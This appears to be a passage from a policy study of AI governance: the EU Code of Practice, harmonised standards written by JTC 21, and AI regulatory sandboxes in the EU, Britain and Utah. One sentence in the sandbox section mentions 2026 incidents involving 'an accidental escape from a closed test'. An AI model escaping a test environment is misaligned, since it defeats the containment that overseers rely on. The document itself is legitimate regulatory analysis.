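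The description of the Act fits what has happened since, as developers still choose many of their own methods and the Commission is already reviewing the systemic-risk threshold. The point about concentration is weaker for frontier AI, where a few companies matter most. Several of them signed the Code despite being based outside Europe, which looks more like the Brussels effect.

Besides a procedural, open-ended law, experimentalists expect somebody to compare results and revise the rules accordingly. Crum was writing in August 2025, before the Office had enforcement powers, and was predicting the Act's likely influence, so the article could not test whether this happens.

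The Office can compare developers, because it receives all their model reports and has put similar questions to several of them. It may well be doing so in private. But the Code has no common performance measures, and companies can test for the same danger in different ways, as the invented firms Alder and Birch did. Developers do not see one another's full reports. They meet in the Taskforce, but the July discussion was about what the Code requires, and CADE's summary mentions no comparison of the companies' results. Without such a comparison, a developer with unusually weak tests does not have to defend them to people with the expertise to challenge them.

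EU countries do compare approaches, but mostly on subjects other than frontier models. Uuk reports that at the Board's November meeting, governments exchanged experience on AI literacy, sandboxes, market surveillance and banned practices. National authorities handle much of that work, so they have different approaches to compare. The AI Office is the only supervisor for frontier models, so there is no other European approach to compare with its own. Centralisation prevents developers from choosing the most lenient country, but regulators lose the chance to learn from such comparisons.

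Beyond Europe, Virkkunen is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The 2026 incidents also offer a chance to compare how existing rules have worked, since Virkkunen said that several American states were investigating too. If the regulators shared their findings, each could learn whether the others' reporting duties had caught cases that its own had missed.

### The four questions

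1. Who wrote the rule, and with what mandate? Parliament and the governments wrote the duties in the Act, and thirteen appointed experts wrote the Code. The AI Office now develops the details through guidance and discussions with signatories. It has a legal mandate to supervise developers, but no elected body approves its interpretations.
2. What information comes back, and who sees it? The Office receives safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, complaints and answers to its questions. The Scientific Panel and the AI Board get briefings. The public sees summaries and official statements, and rival developers see little more.
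3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? The Office can change how companies read the Code after a meeting with them, and it can propose a revised Code at any time. Parliament can block a change to the threshold for systemic risk and can amend the Act, but it has no vote on guidelines or the Code.
4. Who can impose what consequence, for missed steps or for bad results? The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties or misleading the Office, and it can have a dangerous model withdrawn. By 6 December 2026 it had sent only requests for information over the summer's incidents, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered them.

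## European technical standards for AI and the private bodies that write them

The EU's Code of Practice is meant to be temporary. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models may rely on a code only until a "harmonised standard" covers the same duties. Private standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. No such standard exists yet for frontier AI. The first ones cover "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, lending or policing, and the committee responsible for them would probably also write those for frontier models. Its slow progress has already led the EU to postpone part of the Act, and critics object that it settles political questions in private.

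### From request to presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually stated only "essential requirements", for example that a toy must be safe, and left the details to standards. The process starts with a request from the European Commission, which for AI went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, in May 2023. The Commission replaced that request in 2025 to match the final AI Act. Its FAQ lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

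Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two associations set up in 2021, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national standards bodies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts more than 1,000 contributors across five working groups and the national bodies. Commission officials attend and explain the law but do not draft or vote.

Anyone may comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry run by the national bodies. Those bodies then hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. After the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and its own request. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

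Citation creates a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that suspects a company following the standard must prove a breach, while other companies must show by their own means that they comply. The Commission's FAQ describes this benefit as unique to harmonised standards, which supports the lawyers who found no such presumption in the Code.

Only one AI standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting its systems. Two catalogue entries, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), give the dates of the enquiry and the vote. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard takes legal effect.

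| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, with comments from anyone | Opened 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
| Citation | Commission | October 2026 |

According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption of conformity extends only to Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. It therefore covers a provider's procedures, and a provider whose hiring software discriminates can still breach other articles even if its quality system fully follows the standard.

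This first standard took about three years and five months from request to citation, faster than the six-year European average reported in Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). CEN and CENELEC review a standard at least every five years, compared with every two for the Code. A revision normally goes through another enquiry and vote, and the Commission must cite the new version before it carries the presumption of conformity.

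### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. Slides they prepared for the Council of the EU show that the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start. Companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if CEN and CENELEC had met the new deadline.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that they gave drafting to small groups and paused new projects. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in that case the committee deals with enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

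This kind of iterative rule-making is risky because a text could acquire legal force with a serious flaw that a consumer group had pointed out during the enquiry. The associations promised to start on the next version immediately, but that promise does not set a deadline for finishing it. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a vote anyway.

The other standards are well behind. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but most of the important standards for the Act are still in development. The published documents include a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry only in May 2026, as did the draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives May 2027 as the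 planned publication date for the logging standard.

The Commission responded by asking the legislature for more time. Virkkunen said the supporting standards and guidelines had to be ready before the rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The amending law of July 2026 delayed the rules for uses such as recruitment and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys now start on 2 August 2028.

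JTC 21's slow progress delayed an act of Parliament, though nobody on the committee had a mandate to do that. The legislature has made another such delay less likely. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on when standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If standards are late again, companies will have less time to adapt. Even if the logging standard arrives on schedule, they will have only about three months left once the Commission has cited it, assuming that takes three months, as it did for EN 18286.

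### When frontier AI gets its own standards

JTC 21 has no deadline for standards on general-purpose models, because the Commission's current request covers only the high-risk rules. If the Commission requested them in early 2027 and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, they would take effect in mid-2030, or in 2033 at the average pace. They could take longer than EN 18286 because it covers quality management, an old discipline with plenty of precedents, while testing models for dangerous abilities is newer and has fewer.

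A Commission proposal from October 2026 aims to cut the average time for setting standards to four years. It would also set binding deadlines and, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports, bring in other standards organisations for urgent or highly specialised work. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

Once the Commission cites a standard for general-purpose models, the Code loses its special role for the duties the standard covers. Developers would have to follow the standard or show that they comply by another adequate method. The committee might well copy much of the Code, which would give the choices of thirteen appointed experts a legal presumption they did not have in the Code.

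The change would also alter the developers' bargaining position. They could no longer threaten to withhold a signature, because a standard does not require one, but they could send staff to help write the text, which they could not do with the Code.

### Political choices in technical language

Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't give a number. Suppose a program that sorts job applications wrongly rejects 4 percent of qualified men and 6 percent of qualified women. Engineers can measure the gap and estimate the cost of narrowing it, but whether two percentage points is acceptable is a question about fairness. A standard can set a limit, or require each provider to set its own and write down the reasons. Both are political choices, and the second leaves the decision to the provider.

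The European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes the checklist that officials use to review draft standards. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. It is difficult to see how a committee could do both on a question like acceptable risk. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* repeats the Ombudsman's concern that AI standards leave private bodies wide discretion over fundamental rights.

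JTC 21 can adopt existing international standards, but the European Commission found a well-known one on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it defines "risk" differently from the Act. The Act is concerned with harm to people, whereas management standards of this kind generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, which a company can manage very well while still harming people.

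### Who sits on the committee

No public register shows who JTC 21's experts work for, and the available figures conflict. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 percent of the 143 members it had identified came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a survey that the committee began two months later, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

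Both figures could be accurate. A self-employed consultant might appear as a consultant in one count and as an independent in the other, and people who care about diversity may have been more willing to answer the survey. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that the standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms.

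Some members have more than one role. In *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian opinion piece in Digi.no, a JTC 21 member disclosed both that membership and their work advising companies on AI. Readers could consider both roles when judging the advice, but they relied on the author to disclose them. The code of conduct for meetings forbids participants from revealing who said something, or who that person works for, without consent.

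Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the information under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes directly and held nothing showing the experts' affiliations. Several of its officials can log in to the platform where the committee keeps its papers, but the platform belongs to CEN and the international standards body ISO, and it shows only which national body appointed each expert.

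### What the Court of Justice changed

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has twice had to decide whether a privately written standard is law. In the first case, James Elliott Construction sued its supplier after the crushed rock beneath a youth centre it had built in Dublin swelled and damaged the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock. In 2016 the Court ruled that it could, because a cited standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The Court reasoned that the Commission requests the standard, monitors the work and gives it legal effect.

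After *James Elliott*, the Commission could no longer treat standards as purely private documents. It has since rewritten its template for requesting standards, issued guidance on checking them, and moved their citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. But the judgment left drafting to private bodies and did not give the public a right to read the standards.

The Court of Justice established that right in *Public.Resource.Org* in 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned it, holding that people have an overriding interest in seeing rules that form part of EU law.

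The Commission must now release a cited standard on request, but the standards bodies may still sell copies, and sales help fund their work. A citizen who does not know they can request a standard may therefore pay for a text with legal force. The October 2026 proposal would put about 3,650 harmonised standards online for free, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*.

The Commission reads the 2024 judgment as covering only cited standards, which would give the public no right to a standard's text until the committee has finished it. It argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so it must withhold them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was less certain. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*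 (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration, because the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. Anjinho still made non-binding suggestions for making the process more transparent.

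### How far the safeguards go

Defenders of the system argue that the national vote stops one company from pushing a standard through by filling a working group, because the company would also have to persuade standards bodies in many countries. The vote does limit a single firm, but it is less effective against a whole industry. A multinational can join several national committees through its subsidiaries, and the national bodies are often private associations themselves.

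EU law reserves a role for organisations representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. The Commission gives the four main ones a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, including AI. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and Small Business Standards leads the one on risk and quality management, which gives it some control over that group's agenda. But none of the four can vote on the final text, and the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still limit their involvement.

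The Commission's power to refuse citation is stronger, since an uncited standard gives companies no presumption of conformity. The Commission has also reviewed drafts while they could still be changed. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all of them and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If a defect emerges after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

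The Commission can also replace a missing or inadequate standard with "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself after a vote by representatives of the member states. The Act allows this when the standards bodies miss their deadline or neglect fundamental rights. This could work as a penalty default, because the private bodies would lose control of the text. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026, after long delays, that it had no plans to write any. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, wants them to remain exceptional and recommends clearer safeguards for how officials draft them.

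The best argument for the present system is that it needs industry's expertise. A dozen officials can review a set of drafts, but writing ten sets of technical requirements takes many more people, and most of those who build AI systems work in industry. The Commission therefore rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which bar members with conflicts of interest and so would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The need for expertise is a good reason not to ban such people, but it does not explain why the public may not know who employs them. On that point, the Commission answered only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

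Technical drafting can be more open, as it is at NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department, whose own staff write its guidance on AI. In July 2024 NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which covers how developers should assess and reduce the risk that their models will be misused. It took comments for about six weeks, then published a revised draft in January 2025 and asked for comments again. In January 2026 it invited comments on a draft about automated tests of language models. Anyone can read such drafts for free and write to NIST directly. NIST generally publishes the comments it receives, so outsiders can compare a company's request with the next version.

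NIST can be this open partly because it does not depend on income from selling standards. Its guidance also matters less, since following it creates no legal presumption, and its staff can ignore any comment without holding a vote. The European process gives more people a formal say in a text that matters more, but the public can see much less of how they use that say.

### The four questions

1. Who wrote the rule, and with what mandate? Experts appointed by national standards bodies write it, at the request of the Commission. Parliament and the governments chose this method in the AI Act but left questions such as how much risk is acceptable largely open.
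2. What information comes back, and who sees it? CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months on the AI work. The public can comment on finished drafts and ask for cited standards, but cannot see the minutes or the experts' employers. Providers must monitor their own systems after sale, but the committee has no systematic way to compare what they find.
3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? JTC 21 revises a standard, normally with another enquiry and vote, and the Commission decides whether to cite the new version. Parliament can object to a cited standard but cannot rewrite it.
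4. Who can impose what consequence, for missed steps or for bad results? From December 2027, national authorities can penalise providers that breach most of the high-risk rules, but they must first rebut the presumption if the provider followed a cited standard. The Commission can refuse a poor standard or replace it. When the committee missed its deadlines, the EU moved the law's starting date instead.

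## Regulatory sandboxes in Europe, Britain and the United States

The committee that writes Europe's AI standards has no systematic way to learn how products built to those standards perform. Regulators can get such knowledge from sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited trials. A company that lets officials watch gets advice, protection from fines or an exemption from a rule in return. The officials can then use what they see to improve the rule for everyone.

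Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. A sandbox is closer in design to the experimentalist cycle than a code or a standard is, because one of its stated purposes is to learn from trials. In practice, though, companies benefit as soon as they enter, while any change to the rules comes much later. Most AI sandboxes also deal with products such as diagnostic software and have little to do with frontier models.

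### From application to exit report

Articles 57 and 58 of the EU AI Act prescribe the steps of a sandbox. Their amended text appears in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*.

| Step | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A company applies, and the national authority answers within three months. Small firms generally pay nothing. | The selection criteria |
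| Plan | The company and the authority agree on aims, methods, conditions and a time limit. | Usually nothing |
| Relief | Authorities may not fine a company that keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. | The general rule in the Act |
| Supervision | Officials look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They can suspend the test or end it. | Usually nothing at the time |
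| Exit | The authority writes a report on the tests and their results, and certifies what the company did if asked. | The exit report, if both sides agree to publish it |
| Lessons | The authority reports every year on results, incidents and possible changes to the law. | The annual report or an abstract of it |

The relief covers only fines, so a company must still meet its duties and compensate anyone its experiment harms. This is a sensible arrangement for diagnostic monitoring, because the company can discuss its mistakes with officials in time to fix the product.

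The rules on exit reports are less helpful. A company can keep its report from the public, and the European Commission and the AI Board can read it only if the company agrees. A company whose test went badly can therefore withhold the details from the two bodies best placed to compare it with tests in other countries. The national authority still knows what happened and must include incidents in its annual report, but it can choose to publish only an abstract of that report.

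Those annual reports are the main way trials can lead to better rules. They must include recommendations on revising the AI Act where relevant, an unusually explicit duty to question the law. The Commission must take the reports into account "where appropriate", but it does not have to respond to recommendations or explain why it rejected them.

Article 59 lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest, such as detecting disease, and requires the authority to publish a short summary of each project. Article 60 lets companies run tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox if they have an approved plan and, in most cases, the consent of the people involved. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the company can generally treat the plan as approved.

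### What the EU changed in July 2026

Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working AI sandbox, five countries were setting one up and 16 had not announced any plans. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Ahern (2025) saw three difficulties: building enough skilled staff, coordinating between countries, and making the schemes attractive to companies.

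The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that also postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late, gave governments another year, until 2 August 2027, to set up sandboxes. It also extended real-world testing under Article 60 to products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets governments permit similar tests for products such as cars and aircraft, provided they write their own testing rules and notify the Commission before applying them.

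Under the new dates, most countries will learn their first lessons from sandboxes too late to improve the rules for AI in hiring and policing before companies have to follow them. Those rules start in December 2027. An authority's first annual report is due one year after its sandbox opens, so a country that opens its sandbox on the deadline will report in August 2028, eight months after the rules start.

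Spain started its sandbox early and closed it in June 2026, after receiving 44 applications and spending about €4.3 million, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Marcelin counts 12 AI systems in the scheme, or about €360,000 each, although the money also paid for work that other companies can use. Participants received training, adapted their products and checked them against the Act. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so officials had no fines to waive.

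The main output was a set of practical guides to compliance. These are useful to small firms, especially while most standards are missing, but they explain how to follow the rules and do not test whether the rules work. A test would have to compare how the 12 systems performed before and after the changes the Act required.

National sandboxes also create a risk that companies will choose the least demanding country, as Marcelin warns. The EU avoided this risk for frontier models by giving them a single supervisor. Article 58 makes choosing a lenient country more tempting, because taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effect in all the others. The Commission has tried to limit the differences between countries with common binding rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. According to the Greek news site Newmoney, one of these rules limits sandboxes to products that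 are new to the market or have changed substantially.

On 4 December 2026, the member states also agreed on principles for sandboxes in every field. According to the Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, the principles call for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and for guidance on evaluating results. They are only a recommendation, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets the Commission's proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Simplifying regulation this way would give sandboxes real influence over the law, but it would also presume that trials should lead to fewer rules.

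### The small part that reaches frontier models

Sandboxes under the AI Act test AI systems, such as chatbots, not the general-purpose models inside them. The duties in the Code of Practice, such as assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, therefore fall outside the national sandboxes and remain under the AI Office's supervision.

The 2026 amendments created one exception, which allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises. These include most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A new assistant from OpenAI or Google could in principle enter. The Office would see the product in use before release, whereas a model report may reach the Office only when the model goes on sale.

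Frontier developers may never benefit much from a sandbox run by the AI Office. The Office does not have to open one, and if it does, it must give priority to small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones. The biggest developers also have little need for free legal advice. They might want the protection from fines, but its extent is unclear. Article 57 rules out fines for "infringements of this Regulation", so a developer could argue that the protection extends to its duties for the underlying model. The better reading is probably that it covers only what the sandbox plan and the officials' guidance dealt with, but no court has ruled on this.

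EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the Act's exclusion for testing before a product goes on the market does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It remains unclear whether the Act covered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026, because its provisions on real-world testing assume a planned trial of a product, and an accidental escape from a closed test fits them poorly.

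### What Britain's AI Airlock found

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock for software that counts as a medical device. Its second phase lasted from April 2025 to May 2026. MHRA received 51 applications, about three quarters of them from small or very small firms, and accepted seven, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Three tested their products over about five months. The other four only took part in workshops, where doctors, officials, patients and technical specialists discussed hypothetical situations.

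The tests were cautious, and even those labelled "real-world" used old or synthetic data and did not affect anyone's treatment. The MHRA therefore had little need to relax its rules. The companies did all the testing and analysis, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. Officials helped frame the questions and choose the methods but did not produce independent results. The candidates' reports are public, however, which EU law does not guarantee.

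Much of the work concerned updates. Device law developed around products that stay the same after sale, while AI software may change every few weeks. One solution is a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer agrees in advance which changes it may make and which tests each change must pass. NHS England, which runs England's health service, tried this for a tool that summarises patients' discharge notes. Its plan covered changes to the tool's instructions, its reference data and the general-purpose model it was built on. Under the plan, an update could not go ahead if the new version's summaries contained too many invented facts or left too much out.

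This was the closest the Airlock came to frontier AI. The NHS team found that replacing the underlying model could be a minor or a major change, depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family and reasoned in the same way. A medical device regulator therefore has to pay attention to decisions by model developers it does not supervise.

Other candidates exposed weaknesses in the usual measures of safety. Octopath, a tool for detecting cancer in tissue samples, found about 91 percent of cases, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week. A skin tool from DeepX raised the question of how to detect poor performance on skin tones that are rare in a product's data when its average results are good. The MHRA also concluded that human oversight can weaken over time, because people check a system less carefully once they have seen it get many cases right.

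Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the Airlock programme using interviews, surveys and observation. Participants were very satisfied with its management and with the chance to talk openly to the regulator. Some found the workshops too theoretical or dominated by people with more regulatory expertise. Technical experts wanted six to twelve months for testing. The most consistent complaint was that the programme had not yet led to enough clear guidance or policy changes. These methods can establish what participants thought of the programme, but not whether it made any device safer.

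The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 changed one relevant rule by introducing formal provisions on change control plans, which Airlock candidates had wanted. The provisions apply only to devices that an outside body must approve, which excludes the lowest-risk devices and most laboratory tests. Britain was already reforming its device law, and the MHRA does not credit the Airlock with the change.

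The programme's other results are 31 recommendations to the MHRA, manufacturers and the bodies that approve devices. Most are to write guidance or consider a problem. The MHRA states that the programme report is not formal guidance. The government has since promised £1.2 million a year until 2029 for a third phase, and the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists turning the findings into guidance among its aims. After two years, the Airlock has identified good questions, but answering them depends on whether the MHRA finds time to write the guidance.

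### Money raised as a measure of success

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. It admitted firms in groups and usually gave them about six months to test a product on a limited number of customers. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), the best-known statistical study of a sandbox, examines whether entering this one helped firms attract investors.

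The FCA picked promising firms that might have raised money anyway, so the economists compared firms that entered the sandbox earlier with those that entered later. Because the later firms had also passed the FCA's selection, their funding before entry gives a fairer idea than other start-ups' funding of what the earlier entrants would have raised without the sandbox.

Firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering a regulatory sandbox, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The study found signs of two causes: investors knew more about firms that the regulator had examined, and the firms faced less cost and uncertainty in dealing with the rules.

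These are real benefits, but funding does not measure consumer protection. A lender that hides its charges well may attract investors. To judge protection, a researcher would need to know whether customers of sandbox firms lost more money, made more complaints or had more trouble getting refunds than customers of similar firms outside the sandbox. A regulator that reports only funding figures is accounting for growth, which may be part of its job, but not for consumer protection, which is the reason it supervises the firms.

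### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than Britain by letting AI make decisions about real patients. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how a physician's involvement decreases in stages. The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

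| Patients | What the physician does | What can happen to a bad prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | The patient may already be using the treatment |
| 501 onwards | Checks a sample each week | Nobody may ever look at it |

Starting with mild treatments for a common condition is sensible, since most mistakes will only cause irritation or delay better care. Some mistakes are more serious. For example, doctors avoid certain acne creams during pregnancy, and a rash that looks like acne may be something else.

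The number of patients limits what the first two stages can reveal. If the software makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, mistakes are independent and the physician catches every one, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients is 61 percent (0.995 to the hundredth power). The pilot would probably enter its second stage with a perfect record. By the 500th patient, the chance of seeing no mistakes falls to 8 percent, so the second stage would probably expose the fault, but some patients would already have received the wrong treatment. If the software makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance that 500 reviews would find nothing is again 61 percent.

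Weekly sampling finds faults more slowly. If the software wrote 300 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 15 of them, a new fault affecting one prescription in 100 would appear in about 14 percent of the weekly samples. On average, the physician would take about seven weeks to find it, and around 21 patients would have received a faulty prescription by then. These volumes are invented, but any small sample has the same problem. The Airlock's finding about oversight suggests that detection could take even longer, because a physician who has agreed with the software hundreds of times may look less closely at the next case.

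The stages depend on how many patients the software has treated, which measures experience rather than quality. A schedule like this also needs thresholds for stopping or going back. For instance, the state could return the pilot to full approval immediately after any prescription that is unsafe in pregnancy, and restart the second stage if the physician disagrees with more than two of the last 100 decisions. It should set these thresholds before the results come in, because afterwards the company will have customers and officials will have a success to defend, and both will find it easier to explain away a bad result.

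If the pilot moves on automatically at patient 101, the stricter check ends unless somebody notices a problem and intervenes. Requiring an official's signature would keep that check in place until the official acts. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign agreements that temporarily relax state rules for a company, and the office reports to a legislative committee. An official there could make the decision using figures from a physician the company does not pay. If the company both supplies the figures and decides what they mean, nobody holds it to account unless a patient sues.

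### Waiving federal rules

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a much broader scheme, the SANDBOX Act. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, name the federal rule it wanted waived, and explain the risks and how it would limit them. The office would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule, which would have 90 days to consider it. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office, which could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The office would also report to Congress each year, so that Congress could decide whether to change the rules permanently.

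The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (Center for American Progress, September 2026), Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner attack the bill as "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The constitutional worry is that the executive could suspend statutes. Congress often states a duty in general terms and relies on an agency's rules to give it effect. If the White House can waive the rule, the statute remains in force, but the company that receives the waiver no longer has to do what the statute requires. A ten-year waiver would continue after the president who granted it had left office.

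Supporters can reply that Congress would be granting this power, and that it has granted similar powers before. For example, the health department may waive parts of the law on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, so that states can try new approaches. But that power is limited to a single field and belongs to the department that knows the programme. The SANDBOX Act would apply across the government, and would let a White House office overrule an agency on a rule that the agency has experience of enforcing and the office does not. Congress could answer much of the objection by removing the appeal to the White House office and listing rules that nobody may waive.

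Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, defends sandboxes as a democratic tool in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*. Frazier argues that state AI laws often bind companies, and through them users, in other states. Those people cannot vote for the legislators or escape the law by moving. Private rules avoid this problem if the market is competitive, because dissatisfied users can switch to another company. Companies also learn faster than states because they have more users to study, measure results constantly and can change a policy without a long official procedure.

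Frazier admits that companies may keep their experiments secret and suppress a safeguard that works well for the public but costs them money. The proposed remedy is a sandbox, in which a company would have to share more information with the government in exchange for milder consequences for certain harms. A state could also run proper trials, for instance by having companies test different privacy notices and comparing the results.

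The last suggestion is valuable, and hardly any sandbox does it. Utah could randomly assign some prescriptions to full review and others to sampling, and learn what the weaker check misses. The argument about consumer choice is less convincing for frontier AI. Few companies make the best models, and the people most at risk from a dangerous one, such as victims of a cyberattack, may not be customers who could protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. A sandbox also serves democracy only if voters can read the results, and existing schemes meet Frazier's own condition of prompt and open sharing less well than any other.

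### Capture, endorsement and who gets in

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the industry they supervise. Sandboxes make this more likely because officials select a few companies, work closely with them for months and then announce the results. The Spanish government, for example, declared its own sandbox a success. An official who admitted a company also has a personal interest in seeing it succeed. The AI Act adds to the pressure by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation".

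Defenders of sandboxes have good answers to part of this criticism. Officials cannot learn about a new product without spending time with the people who make it, and without that knowledge they may write a rule that fits nothing on the market. Small firms that take part for six months also have less chance to capture a regulator than a large company that deals with it for decades. Outsiders can help too, and the Airlock's expert committee includes people from the data protection and care quality regulators, while the programme's evaluator came from outside the agency. But Woodnewton still wanted more involvement from patients, and the board that oversees the programme includes industry representatives.

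Companies can also use admission to a sandbox as a seal of approval. The funding study suggests that investors respond to it, and customers may assume that a state-approved product is safe. In the EU the endorsement has some legal force, because inspectors and certifiers must take a company's exit report "positively into account". A sandbox then becomes a light form of certification, which California has chosen to assign to private organizations.

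A regulator can answer that admission to a sandbox means only that a product is worth testing, and that an exit report describes tests without guaranteeing anything. But many customers won't understand this. Publishing the exit report would be a better safeguard, since readers could see what the company tested and what went wrong. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, a company can advertise that it took part in a sandbox and still refuse to publish the report. Regulators could fix this by requiring companies that mention the sandbox in marketing to publish the report, apart from trade secrets.

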